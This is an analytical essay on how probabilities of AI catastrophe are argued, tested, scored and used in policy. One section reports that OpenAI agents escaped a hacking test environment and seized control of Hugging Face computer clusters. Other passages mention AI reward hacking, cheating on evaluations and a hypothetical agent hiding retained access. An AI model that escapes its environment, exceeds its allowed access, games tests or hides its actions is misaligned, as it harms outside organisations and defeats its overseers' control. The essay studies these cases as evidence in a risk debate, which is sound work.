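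A zero probability of AI catastrophe is in one sense the most testable estimate, because a single catastrophe would prove it wrong but wouldn't disprove an estimate of 20 percent. Nothing short of the catastrophe can change it, though, because evidence only multiplies the odds, and zero multiplied by anything is zero. If evidence favours catastrophe by 1,000 to 1, someone who starts at 1 in 100,000 should move to about 1 percent, while someone who starts at zero stays there.

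Narayanan may not mean exactly zero. When Shapira first asked for his number, he said "probably 0%" and then "maybe 5% on the high end", and anyone who takes 5 percent seriously can change their mind in response to evidence. Shapira later asked whether an incident far more shocking than the Hugging Face break-in could make him think that doom might be real. Narayanan said that he already expected "way, way crazier" events. That answer is legitimate, because an event he fully expects shouldn't change his mind, but he then needs to name an event that he doesn't expect.

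He argues that no single AI can take control of the future, because AI involves many competing players and somebody has to pay for every data centre. If an AI system obtained enormous computing power without anyone agreeing to pay for it, that would be evidence against his argument well before any catastrophe.

### What would count against AI as normal technology

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue for a more careful optimism in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), published by the Knight First Amendment Institute. They compare AI with electricity and the internet, which changed the world slowly because people and organisations took decades to adopt them. They give no probabilities, but write that they have tried to make predictions that could show whether AI is behaving like a normal technology.

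"AI as Normal Technology" makes several predictions that could turn out to be false. It predicts that transformative economic and social effects will take decades, and that people and organisations will mostly stay in control while more and more jobs consist of supervising AI. A few years of explosive growth, or a large company run by an AI that no person could overrule, would be evidence against these predictions. The paper also predicts that AI won't clearly outperform trained people at forecasting events such as elections. That prediction may soon be properly tested, because language models now match superforecasters, at least by the Forecasting Research Institute's disputed measure.

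In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (2025), Narayanan and Kapoor later made their position harder to refute. They wrote that the core of their thesis is how AI affects society, not the specific impacts it might have. On their account, many causal steps separate a more capable system from its effects, so people have many chances to intervene. They acknowledged that this seems "almost tautological" to many readers, called it "a very weak claim", and said it would hold even if AI began to improve itself.

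A weak claim is more likely to be true, but it gives less support to the policies based on it. If the thesis is only that a causal chain exists, Yudkowsky could accept it and add that a superintelligence would complete the chain in a week. The disagreement is about how long the chain takes. The original essay predicted decades, which was the riskier and more useful prediction.

In *The Crazy AI People Are Directionally Correct*, Williams (2026) shares much of the doubt that sceptics he respects have about imminent superintelligence. But he argues that their best arguments concern only its speed and scale, and that they mostly accept AI's direction. Another record on a mathematics test is therefore evidence against people who said that AI would stall, but not against these sceptics, who also expected it to improve.

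### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026, proponents of all these theories had the same event to explain. OpenAI was testing its agents' hacking skills when the agents escaped the test environment and broke into part of the live systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. Willison, in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*, notes that they gained administrator control of several of Hugging Face's computer clusters in under 13 hours. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July. OpenAI then asked the company whether OpenAI was affected too, and realised only on 20 July that its own agents were responsible.

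Both sides had already said that AI systems cheat. Yudkowsky and Soares had listed cheating on coding tasks as a sign of alien drives. Barnett and colleagues had named reward hacking, in which a system gets a high score without doing the task properly, as one of the most plausible future risks from AI. Dubach, in *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English*, adds that the UK's AI Security Institute had documented frontier models cheating on evaluations. Nobody quoted here had predicted a break-in at an outside company, but the break-in is a more serious case of the cheating that both sides expected.

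Most interpretations of the incident came from outside the two camps. OpenAI judged that the agents were looking for solutions to the test. Dubach finds this reasonable and says it isn't proof of "a general hostile goal", which fits the view of Barnett and colleagues. A supporter of Yudkowsky and Soares could reply that they predicted systems that pursue a goal without regard for other people's property, not systems that hate people. Haldar, in *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Hack*, calls the incident a systems problem more than an alignment problem, and Recorded Future's *The Hugging Face Incident Was a Governance Failure* blames governance.

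Suppose an undecided reader is considering three theories. The first is that AI has alien drives that will end in catastrophe. The second is that AI cheats, but developers will fix its faults as they appear. The third is that AI agents stay within the limits their developers set. The numbers below are invented, and the middle column shows the probability, under each theory, of a break-in like this one by the end of 2026.

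| Theory | Reader's belief before | Probability of a break-in | Reader's belief after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alien drives | 20% | 60% | 28% |
| Fixable cheating | 60% | 50% | 71% |
| Obedient agents | 20% | 2% | 1% |

The break-in almost eliminates the theory of obedient agents, so supporters of each of the other two theories can truthfully say that it made their view more probable. But however shocking the event was, it barely changed the odds between those two, from 3 to 1 in favour of fixable cheating to 2.5 to 1, because both theories made it about equally likely.

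Finer details might distinguish alien drives from mere cheating. An agent that is only cheating to get a high score has no reason to continue once it has the answers. Suppose an agent with alien drives has a 30 percent chance of keeping its access and hiding it, while an agent that is merely cheating has a 3 percent chance. Finding that an agent did so would favour alien drives by 10 to 1. Dubach notes that the disclosures don't state the agents' stop conditions, which makes it harder to judge what the agents would have done next.

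The incident was a more direct test of Narayanan and Kapoor's claim that benefits and risks "are realized when AI is deployed, not when it is developed". According to OpenAI, the model that mainly drove the attack was an internal research prototype that it never intended to release, and the agents lacked the safeguards it uses in its products. The harm therefore came during development, unless any model with a route to the internet counts as deployed. But Dubach's remedy, a network rule that the model can't override, fits Narayanan and Kapoor's argument that many of the limits on AI should lie outside the AI system.

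Barnett and colleagues expect developers to observe problems and correct them while AI is still weak enough to stop. That partly happened. People noticed the attack and revoked the stolen credentials, but the victim noticed first, and OpenAI took days to recognise its own agents. Yudkowsky and Soares can accept all of this too, because they think success against weak systems doesn't show that the same methods will work on a system that could win.

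Each side could make the next incident more informative by saying now what would change its mind. Yudkowsky and Soares might say they would reconsider if an AI system repeatedly had a real chance to escape, with no sign that it was being tested, and didn't try. For Barnett and colleagues, the evidence might be a series of break-ins that get worse each year even though developers repair every fault they find. Both sides would have to agree on what "worse" means, perhaps by counting the outside organisations affected and the days before anyone notices.

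## Whether such probabilities should be stated, and what could replace them

Governments have to decide what to do about AI before researchers settle these disputes, and experts keep offering them probabilities of catastrophe. In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, the computer scientists Narayanan and Kapoor (2024) argue that governments should not base policy on any of these numbers.

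They reissued the essay in autumn 2026, when p(doom) was back in the news, with a new preface setting out the limits of their claim. They don't accuse forecasters of trying to mislead anyone. They think putting numbers on forecasts is generally good, and Narayanan advises the LEAP survey of experts. They also don't expect AI safety advocates to stop quoting probabilities. They want policymakers who hear "10 percent" to know that it didn't come from a validated model, unlike almost every other figure policymakers receive.

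Narayanan and Kapoor hold governments to a stricter standard than individuals. Someone who offers odds on a horse race doesn't have to explain them, because nobody has to accept them. But a government that restricts the release of open AI models, which anyone can download and modify, burdens people who may think the danger is imaginary. In their view, the government owes those people a justification they couldn't reasonably reject.

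### Frequencies, models and judgement

A forecaster can justify a probability to a sceptic by pointing to past frequencies, by deriving it from a model, or by asking the sceptic to trust her judgement. Narayanan and Kapoor know of no other way, and they argue that none of the three can justify a probability that AI will cause human extinction.

To estimate a probability from past frequencies, a forecaster has to choose a reference class, the set of past cases to count. A car insurer might count drivers in the same city, or only those of the same age, and the choice might change the estimate by about 20 percent. The choice matters more for a country leaving the euro, which could count as a failed negotiation, a withdrawal from a treaty or a forced change of currency. For AI, forecasters have tried the extinction of animal species, the industrial revolution and accidents that killed many people.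 Narayanan and Kapoor reply that none of these shows whether people will build a superintelligence or lose control of it.

Calling the number a personal credence doesn't avoid the reference class problem. Cosmos Institute's *Not Even Wrong* cites the philosopher Alan Hájek, who argued that the problem affects every interpretation of probability. Someone who thinks of AI as one more new technology will start with a probability of extinction near zero, since no technology has wiped out humanity, while someone who thinks of it as the arrival of a more intelligent species will start much higher.

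Even thousands of past cases may not be enough to give a reliable probability. In *Eight reasons that existential risk estimates are so uncertain*, the blogger titotal took a study of more than 13,000 terrorist attacks, in which the number of deaths followed a clear statistical pattern, and extended the pattern to an attack that kills everyone. This gave a probability of 3 in a billion over 50 years, which titotal advises readers not to take seriously. The data cover about three powers of ten in the number of deaths, and the extrapolation covers seven more. The slope of the line also varied so much over the decades that using a different period could change the answer by a factor of billions.

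A good model can make up for a lack of past cases. Nobody has recorded an asteroid impact that ended a civilisation, but astronomers can extrapolate from thousands of small impacts, and physicists can use data from nuclear tests to work out how much dust would ruin the world's harvests. The nearest equivalent for AI is an estimate of the computing power that human-level AI would need, based on guesses about the human brain. Even if those guesses were right, the estimate would not show whether people could control such a system.

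Forecasters have to rely on judgement, and their judgements differ widely. After months of discussion in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, a quarter of the AI experts still put the chance of extinction from AI by 2100 at 12 percent or more, and a quarter put it at 0.25 percent or less. Three-quarters of the superforecasters put it at 1 percent or less.

### Whether a record could expose inflated numbers

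Narayanan and Kapoor argue that a forecaster with a good track record could still exaggerate very small risks, and that the exaggeration would be "simply empirically undetectable". They imagine two forecasters who both know the true probability of every event they are asked about. One always reports it, while the other never gives a figure below 1 percent. If the true probabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 100 percent, their forecasts differ on only about one question in a hundred, and then only slightly. To be 95 percent sure that the better forecaster came out ahead, a judge would need about 100 million questions with the logarithmic score and about a trillion with the Brier score.

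These figures are so large partly because the two forecasters answer different questions, so luck in their questions outweighs the small difference in skill. If both answered the same questions, a similar calculation for the logarithmic score gives roughly 100,000 questions. If every question concerned an event with a true probability below 1 percent, about a thousand would be enough. Cruder exaggeration can be detected with even fewer questions. Suppose someone gives 1 percent to each of 300 independent events whose true probability is one in a million. Almost certainly none will happen, but her forecasts imply only a 4.9 percent chance of that.

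A judge can detect whether a forecaster exaggerates small risks by asking them enough questions about rare events. But the questions would have to be about events such as floods and plane crashes, and the forecaster's record on those may not apply to AI, which is the reference class problem again.

Narayanan and Kapoor also suspect that the published numbers are too high. People who believe that AI will change the world are more likely to become AI researchers, and people who worry about extinction are more likely to take up forecasting. Proper scoring rules may also push the numbers up, since they reward an unsure forecaster for reporting the average of her estimates. If she thinks 0.001, 0.1 and 10 percent are equally likely to be right, her average is 3.4 percent, 34 times her middle estimate. The average is the right figure for someone buying insurance, but a listener who hears "3.4 percent"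 won't guess that she thinks 0.1 percent or less is twice as likely to be right as 10 percent.

They acknowledge that forecasters might also have reasons to underestimate the risk, but leave these out on the grounds that people who want to restrict others' freedom bear the burden of proof. That principle is about who must justify a policy, so it gives no reason to think that the true risk is low.

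### The case for stating a number anyway

Scott Alexander argues in Astral Codex Ten's *In Continued Defense Of Non-Frequentist Probabilities* that nothing is wrong in principle with giving a probability to a unique event. Narayanan and Kapoor largely agree, and several of his arguments are also relevant to their narrower claim about policy.

On the missing reference class, he replies that people know more than they think. They can start with a low probability because most technologies don't destroy the world, then raise it because AI is more likely to do so than a new way of cracking walnuts. Weighing such facts produces an estimate, and people can share it clearly by stating it as a number. Other defenders of forecasting point out that governments have to consider how likely nuclear escalation is, though it has hardly any precedents either. Forecasters on Metaculus put the chance of a Russian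 invasion of Ukraine at 34 percent in mid-December 2021 and at 70 percent by 11 February 2022, about two weeks before it happened. This is good evidence for the value of forecasting, but countries have invaded their neighbours many times, so it is not a close parallel to AI extinction.

Alexander goes too far when he says that someone with no knowledge about whether AI can destroy the world should answer 50 percent. That figure comes from dividing the future into two possibilities. If the same person divided it into extinction, permanent rule by AI and everything else, and gave each an equal chance, extinction would get 33 percent. Alexander doesn't think anyone is that ignorant, so this doesn't undermine his main argument, but it shows that an answer that looks neutral can depend on how the question is described.

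The lack of a model worries him less, because a probability describes the balance between outcomes, not how much the speaker knows. A coin known to be fair has a 50 percent chance of landing heads, and so does a coin known to be biased in an unknown direction. A listener who wants to know how much evidence lies behind the number can ask. This is a fair answer to people who call the number meaningless, but it doesn't resolve the complaint of Narayanan and Kapoor, who did ask and found the answers too weak to justify costly laws.

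Alexander cites the track record of Samotsvety, a team of leading forecasters. An oil trader who used their estimates, say a 17 percent chance of a presidential impeachment, would do better over the years than one who picked numbers at random. But the trader's advantage comes from making many decisions and seeing their results, whereas a government will make only a few large decisions about AI extinction.

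The oil trader also illustrates a broader argument, that decisions imply odds whether or not anyone states them. Suppose a minister refuses to spend $1 billion on a measure that would cut the risk of a $1 trillion disaster by a tenth. If she is weighing only money, she is acting as if the risk were below 1 percent, because at 1 percent the expected saving is exactly $1 billion (0.1 × 0.01 × $1 trillion). titotal reports an older version of this argument from Alexander's blog, that making up a number and then deciding can be better than making up the decision. titotal replies that a made-up number will probably still be bad. The minister may also have refused because she doubts the measure would work, in which case her refusal doesn't show how likely she thinks the disaster is.

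### What numbers reveal and what they hide

Numbers make some disagreements easier to find. A space agency might plan differently for a 5 percent chance of reaching Mars by 2050 than for a 25 percent chance, but Alexander notes that "unlikely" covers both. Numbers also let people check whether estimates fit together. An official can't consistently put the risk of an AI catastrophe at one in a million if she gives a 1 percent chance to a cyberattack that would raise her estimate to one in a thousand. If she had said "negligible", "very unlikely" and "somewhat worried", nobody could have caught the mistake.

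But people can still draw the wrong conclusion from a clear number. Lina Khan, when she chaired the US Federal Trade Commission, called herself a techno-optimist because her p(doom) was only 15 percent, which bewildered experts. Narayanan and Kapoor use the story to show that officials turn numbers back into vague feelings. Yet they relied on a number themselves to explain what was wrong, remarking that her figure is about a thousand times too high for the label, which puts their own limit for a techno-optimist at about 0.015 percent.

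A more serious problem is that the way a question is asked can determine the answer. In a survey by the Forecasting Research Institute that titotal discusses, members of the public gave a median probability of 2 percent for extinction from AI by 2100. In a follow-up, the researchers gave examples of rare events, such as a 1 in 300,000 chance of being killed by lightning, and asked for answers in the form "1 in X". The median fell to 1 in 30 million, 600,000 times lower. Respondents were probably influenced by the numbers they were shown. At least one of the medians must be very wrong, and a policymaker who saw only one would not know how much the answer depended on the question.

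### Probabilities that evidence doesn't bring together

A more technical objection, from 2026, would apply even to forecasters who reasoned perfectly. On this view, a probability is canonical if every reasonable approach to the question gives roughly the same number after accounting for the evidence. The chance of a particular asteroid hitting the Earth is canonical, but the chance of an unprecedented catastrophe such as extinction caused by AI is not.

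Suppose one astronomer thinks an asteroid has a 90 percent chance of hitting Earth and another says 2 percent. A new measurement of its orbit then favours a miss by a million to one. The first astronomer's estimate drops to about 0.0009 percent and the second's to almost nothing, so their starting points no longer matter. Now suppose two people start with the same estimates for an AI catastrophe, and each year without one favours safety by only 1.1 to 1. After ten safe years, their estimates would still be 78 percent and 0.8 percent. It would take 54 safe years in all to bring the first person below 5 percent.

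The two people may not even agree on whether a piece of evidence makes catastrophe more or less likely. If an AI system finds thousands of security holes in common software, one may see a dangerous new ability and the other a chance to repair the holes before criminals find them. If the first multiplies her odds of catastrophe by 1.5 and the second divides his by 1.5, the ratio between their odds grows by a factor of 2.25. News of this kind could keep widening their disagreement for years.

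Reasonable people can start from very different probabilities. One respectable rule gives simpler theories a higher starting probability, halving it for each extra bit (a single yes-or-no choice) needed to write the theory down. But the length of a theory depends on the language it is written in. If a story of doom is 10 bits shorter than a story of safety in one person's language and 10 bits longer in another's, the two people's starting odds differ by a factor of 2<sup>20</sup>, or about a million. The gap is limited, because translating between the two languages adds at most a fixed number of bits, so the objection doesn't mean that any number is as good as any other.

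The world already contains an enormous amount of evidence about algorithms, economics and politics, but a patient reasoner could use it to settle the question only if the rival theories predict different things. How far their predictions differ is disputed. Yudkowsky and Christiano found little to bet on, although the bet they did make changed Christiano's views considerably.

The suggested remedy is for rivals to choose an event that would come before the predicted outcome and agree beforehand whether it should raise or lower everyone's estimate. This amounts to a crux question with the added condition that all the estimates move in the same direction. In the worked example, the METR question about self-copying AI met that condition because a yes raised both people's estimates, although they remained far apart.

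### Belief and Plausibility

Another response is to change the kind of number that experts give. *Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk* (Lohn, 2026), a brief for Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, borrows two measures from evidence theory, a branch of mathematics. Belief is the strength of the evidence for a claim, and plausibility is 1 minus the strength of the evidence against it.

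Lohn explains Belief and Plausibility with a six-sided die. You have seen only three of its faces, one with a star and two blank. You know of one star, so your Belief that a star will come up is 1/6. Only the two blank faces are ruled out, so the Plausibility of a star is 4/6. If someone insists on a probability, you could say 1/3, because one of the three faces you have seen has a star. The gap between 1/6 and 4/6 exists because you haven't seen the other three faces, and it disappears once you have.

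An AI expert could answer in the same way with three numbers that add up to 1: her certainty that a catastrophe will happen (*C*), her certainty that one won't (*N*), and her ignorance (*I*). Belief is *C* and Plausibility is 1 − *N*. Lohn calculates the probability as *C* ÷ (*C* + *N*), which leaves out the ignorance. Another common method, shown in the last column below, splits the ignorance equally between the two outcomes.

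| [*C*, *N*, *I*] | Belief | Plausibility | Probability, Lohn's formula | Probability, ignorance split equally |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The die: [1/6, 2/6, 3/6] | 17% | 67% | 33% | 42% |
| [0.25, 0.75, 0] | 25% | 25% | 25% | 25% |
| [0.001, 0.003, 0.996] | 0.1% | 99.7% | 25% | 49.9% |
| [0.0005, 0.4995, 0.5] | 0.05% | 50.05% | 0.1% | 25.05% |
| [0.0005, 0.0015, 0.998] | 0.05% | 99.85% | 25% | 49.95% |

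The second and third rows show why Lohn finds a bare "25 percent" uninformative. The expert in the second row claims to know everything relevant and thinks a catastrophe is fairly unlikely. The expert in the third row has almost no evidence either way. A minister might prepare for a known danger after hearing the expert in the second row and commission research after hearing the one in the third, but both experts would give her the same p(doom).

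In the last two rows, Lohn tries to explain a 250-fold disagreement between sceptics, at 0.1 percent, and people concerned about AI, at 25 percent. The two groups could have the same Belief in a catastrophe and differ only in how much evidence they see against it. Lohn doesn't claim that their Belief was actually equal. From the reasons they gave, he thinks the concerned group probably saw more evidence for a catastrophe and the sceptics more evidence against it. His figures are the starting medians from *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, and by the end of that study the ratio had fallen to about 167. He also describes the 25 percent as a probability of extinction, although the study also counted a lasting collapse.

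The last column shows a weakness in the method. The sceptic in the fourth row has a probability of catastrophe of 0.1 percent by Lohn's formula, but about 25 percent if half of her ignorance counts towards catastrophe. The three numbers record her ignorance but don't determine how to convert it into a single probability, so a minister who needs one figure for a budget still has to choose a rule.

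Combining the Beliefs of several experts also requires choosing a rule. Suppose one expert is 15 percent certain of catastrophe and another is 20 percent certain, and their evidence is independent. If both assign the remainder to ignorance, their combined Belief in catastrophe is 32 percent, because neither has any reason to doubt it. If both assign the remainder to certainty that no catastrophe will happen, the combined Belief is 4.2 percent under one standard rule and 3 percent under another. Lohn admits that it is an important shortcoming to have several rules that sometimes give strange results. He also warns that experts may be worse at estimating Belief than probability, since they have had less practice.

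### Scoring a range

A forecaster can also show her ignorance by giving a range, such as "between 20 and 60 percent". Ranges are easier to explain than Belief and Plausibility, and for a single expert the two can convey nearly the same information. The nearly ignorant expert in the third row of the table could say "between 0.1 and 99.7 percent". Lohn cautions that Belief and Plausibility can't be treated as the ends of a range in some cases where experts conflict. These ranges also differ from the range that a vague word produces, because a forecaster can define "catastrophe" perfectly and still give a wide range if she has little evidence.

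Neither format makes a forecast about extinction easier to check, and a range from 0.1 to 99.7 percent is so wide that hardly any result could count against it.

Ranges are harder to score than single numbers, even for tomorrow's rain. Suppose a forecaster's evidence supports anything from 20 to 60 percent, and a sponsor wants to reward her for reporting that range. Any formula he chooses will give the range one penalty if it rains and another if it doesn't. If he averages the Brier scores of the two ends, the penalty is 0.40 if it rains and 0.20 if it doesn't. A forecast of exactly 40 percent would get 0.36 or 0.16, which is lower in both cases, so she would score better by claiming more precision than her evidence supports.

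The sponsor could lower the penalties for the range to 0.36 and 0.16, but then she would do equally well by saying "40 percent". If he lowered them to 0.30 and 0.10, a colleague whose credence was 40 percent would do better by pretending to be unsure. Every pair of penalties has one of three faults: some exact number beats the range whatever happens, some exact number ties with it, or the range beats an honest exact number.

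Seidenfeld, Schervish and Kadane (2011), in *Forecasting with Imprecise Probabilities*, extended the Brier score to forecasts with a lower and an upper probability. In 2012 they published a general proof that no score for such forecasts can be strictly proper if it is a single real number and changes without jumps as the forecast changes. Under a strictly proper score, an honest forecast always beats every other forecast.

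Philosophers disagree about what follows. Mayo-Wilson and Wheeler, in *Scoring imprecise credences*, use a slightly more general version of the theorem against Jim Joyce, who held that accuracy makes beliefs rational and that a set of probabilities models belief better than a single number does. They argue that nobody can keep both views. Someone who prefers ranges could drop the first view and say that a range is the right response to thin evidence even if no score rewards it. That position is respectable, but it gives up the usual way of finding out who forecasts well.

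Singh, Chau and Muandet (2025), in *Truthful Elicitation of Imprecise Forecasts*, avoid the theorem's conclusion by involving the person who will use the forecast. In a simplified version, the sponsor announces that he will toss a coin after the forecaster gives her range, then act on and score only the lower end if it lands heads, or only the upper end if it lands tails. Suppose she settles her own indecision by the same rule, using her 20 percent as the probability if the coin lands heads and her 60 percent if it lands tails. Each end is then an ordinary Brier forecast, and she should report both honestly.

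The method works only if the forecaster adopts the sponsor's rule. If she always works from the middle of her range instead, she does best by reporting 40 percent for both ends, and the sponsor learns nothing about her uncertainty. The sponsor must also find out whether it rained, so the method can't be used to score a forecast of extinction.

### Acting on a number that nobody can score

A policymaker who hears "10 percent" can first ask where the number came from. Lohn recommends also asking how strong the evidence is that the catastrophe will happen, and how strong the evidence is that it won't. The policymaker should also ask whether the number assumes that governments will act. A reader of Narayanan and Kapoor's essay pointed out that the risk from a large asteroid looks tiny if the forecaster assumes that someone will deflect it, but that low estimate is no reason to cancel the deflection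 programme. It is harder to say what doing nothing would mean for AI, because companies make their systems more controllable anyway in order to sell them.

A policymaker may not need a precise probability to choose a policy. The Cosmos Institute notes that governments prepare for pandemics without agreeing on the chance of the next one. It suggests funding several approaches at once, preferring cheap, reversible measures, and requiring observable milestones before spending more. Narayanan and Kapoor similarly want policies compatible with a range of estimates that do some good even if the risk is negligible.

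A calculation with invented figures shows the limits of this advice. Suppose a catastrophe would do $1 trillion of damage. Better computer security costs $2 billion, prevents $5 billion in losses from ordinary hacking whatever happens, and cuts the risk of catastrophe by a twentieth. Halting the training of the largest AI models costs $40 billion and cuts the risk by half.

| Risk of catastrophe | Net benefit of better security | Net benefit of a halt |
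|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | $3.05 billion | −$39.5 billion |
| 5% | $5.5 billion | −$15 billion |
| 25% | $15.5 billion | $85 billion |

Better security is worth paying for at every level of risk, so a minister can approve it without deciding whose p(doom) to believe. But if the risk is 25 percent and she approves nothing else, she gives up a far larger benefit. A reader of Narayanan and Kapoor's essay made this objection, asking whether policies shouldn't also be good on balance if the risk is high. Narayanan and Kapoor reject restrictions on AI development, predicting that these would probably increase existential risk. That prediction is no better supported by a reference class or a tested record than the forecasts they criticise.

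If the minister can choose only one of the two measures, the halt is the better choice when the risk is above about 9.6 percent. She therefore only has to decide which side of 9.6 percent the risk is on, not whether it is 0.1 or 5 percent, or 25 or 90. Experts who disagree about nearly everything else may agree about that. The threshold depends on her estimates of costs and effects. If the halt would cost $20 billion instead of $40 billion, for example, it falls to about 5 percent. But she can check some of these estimates within a few years.
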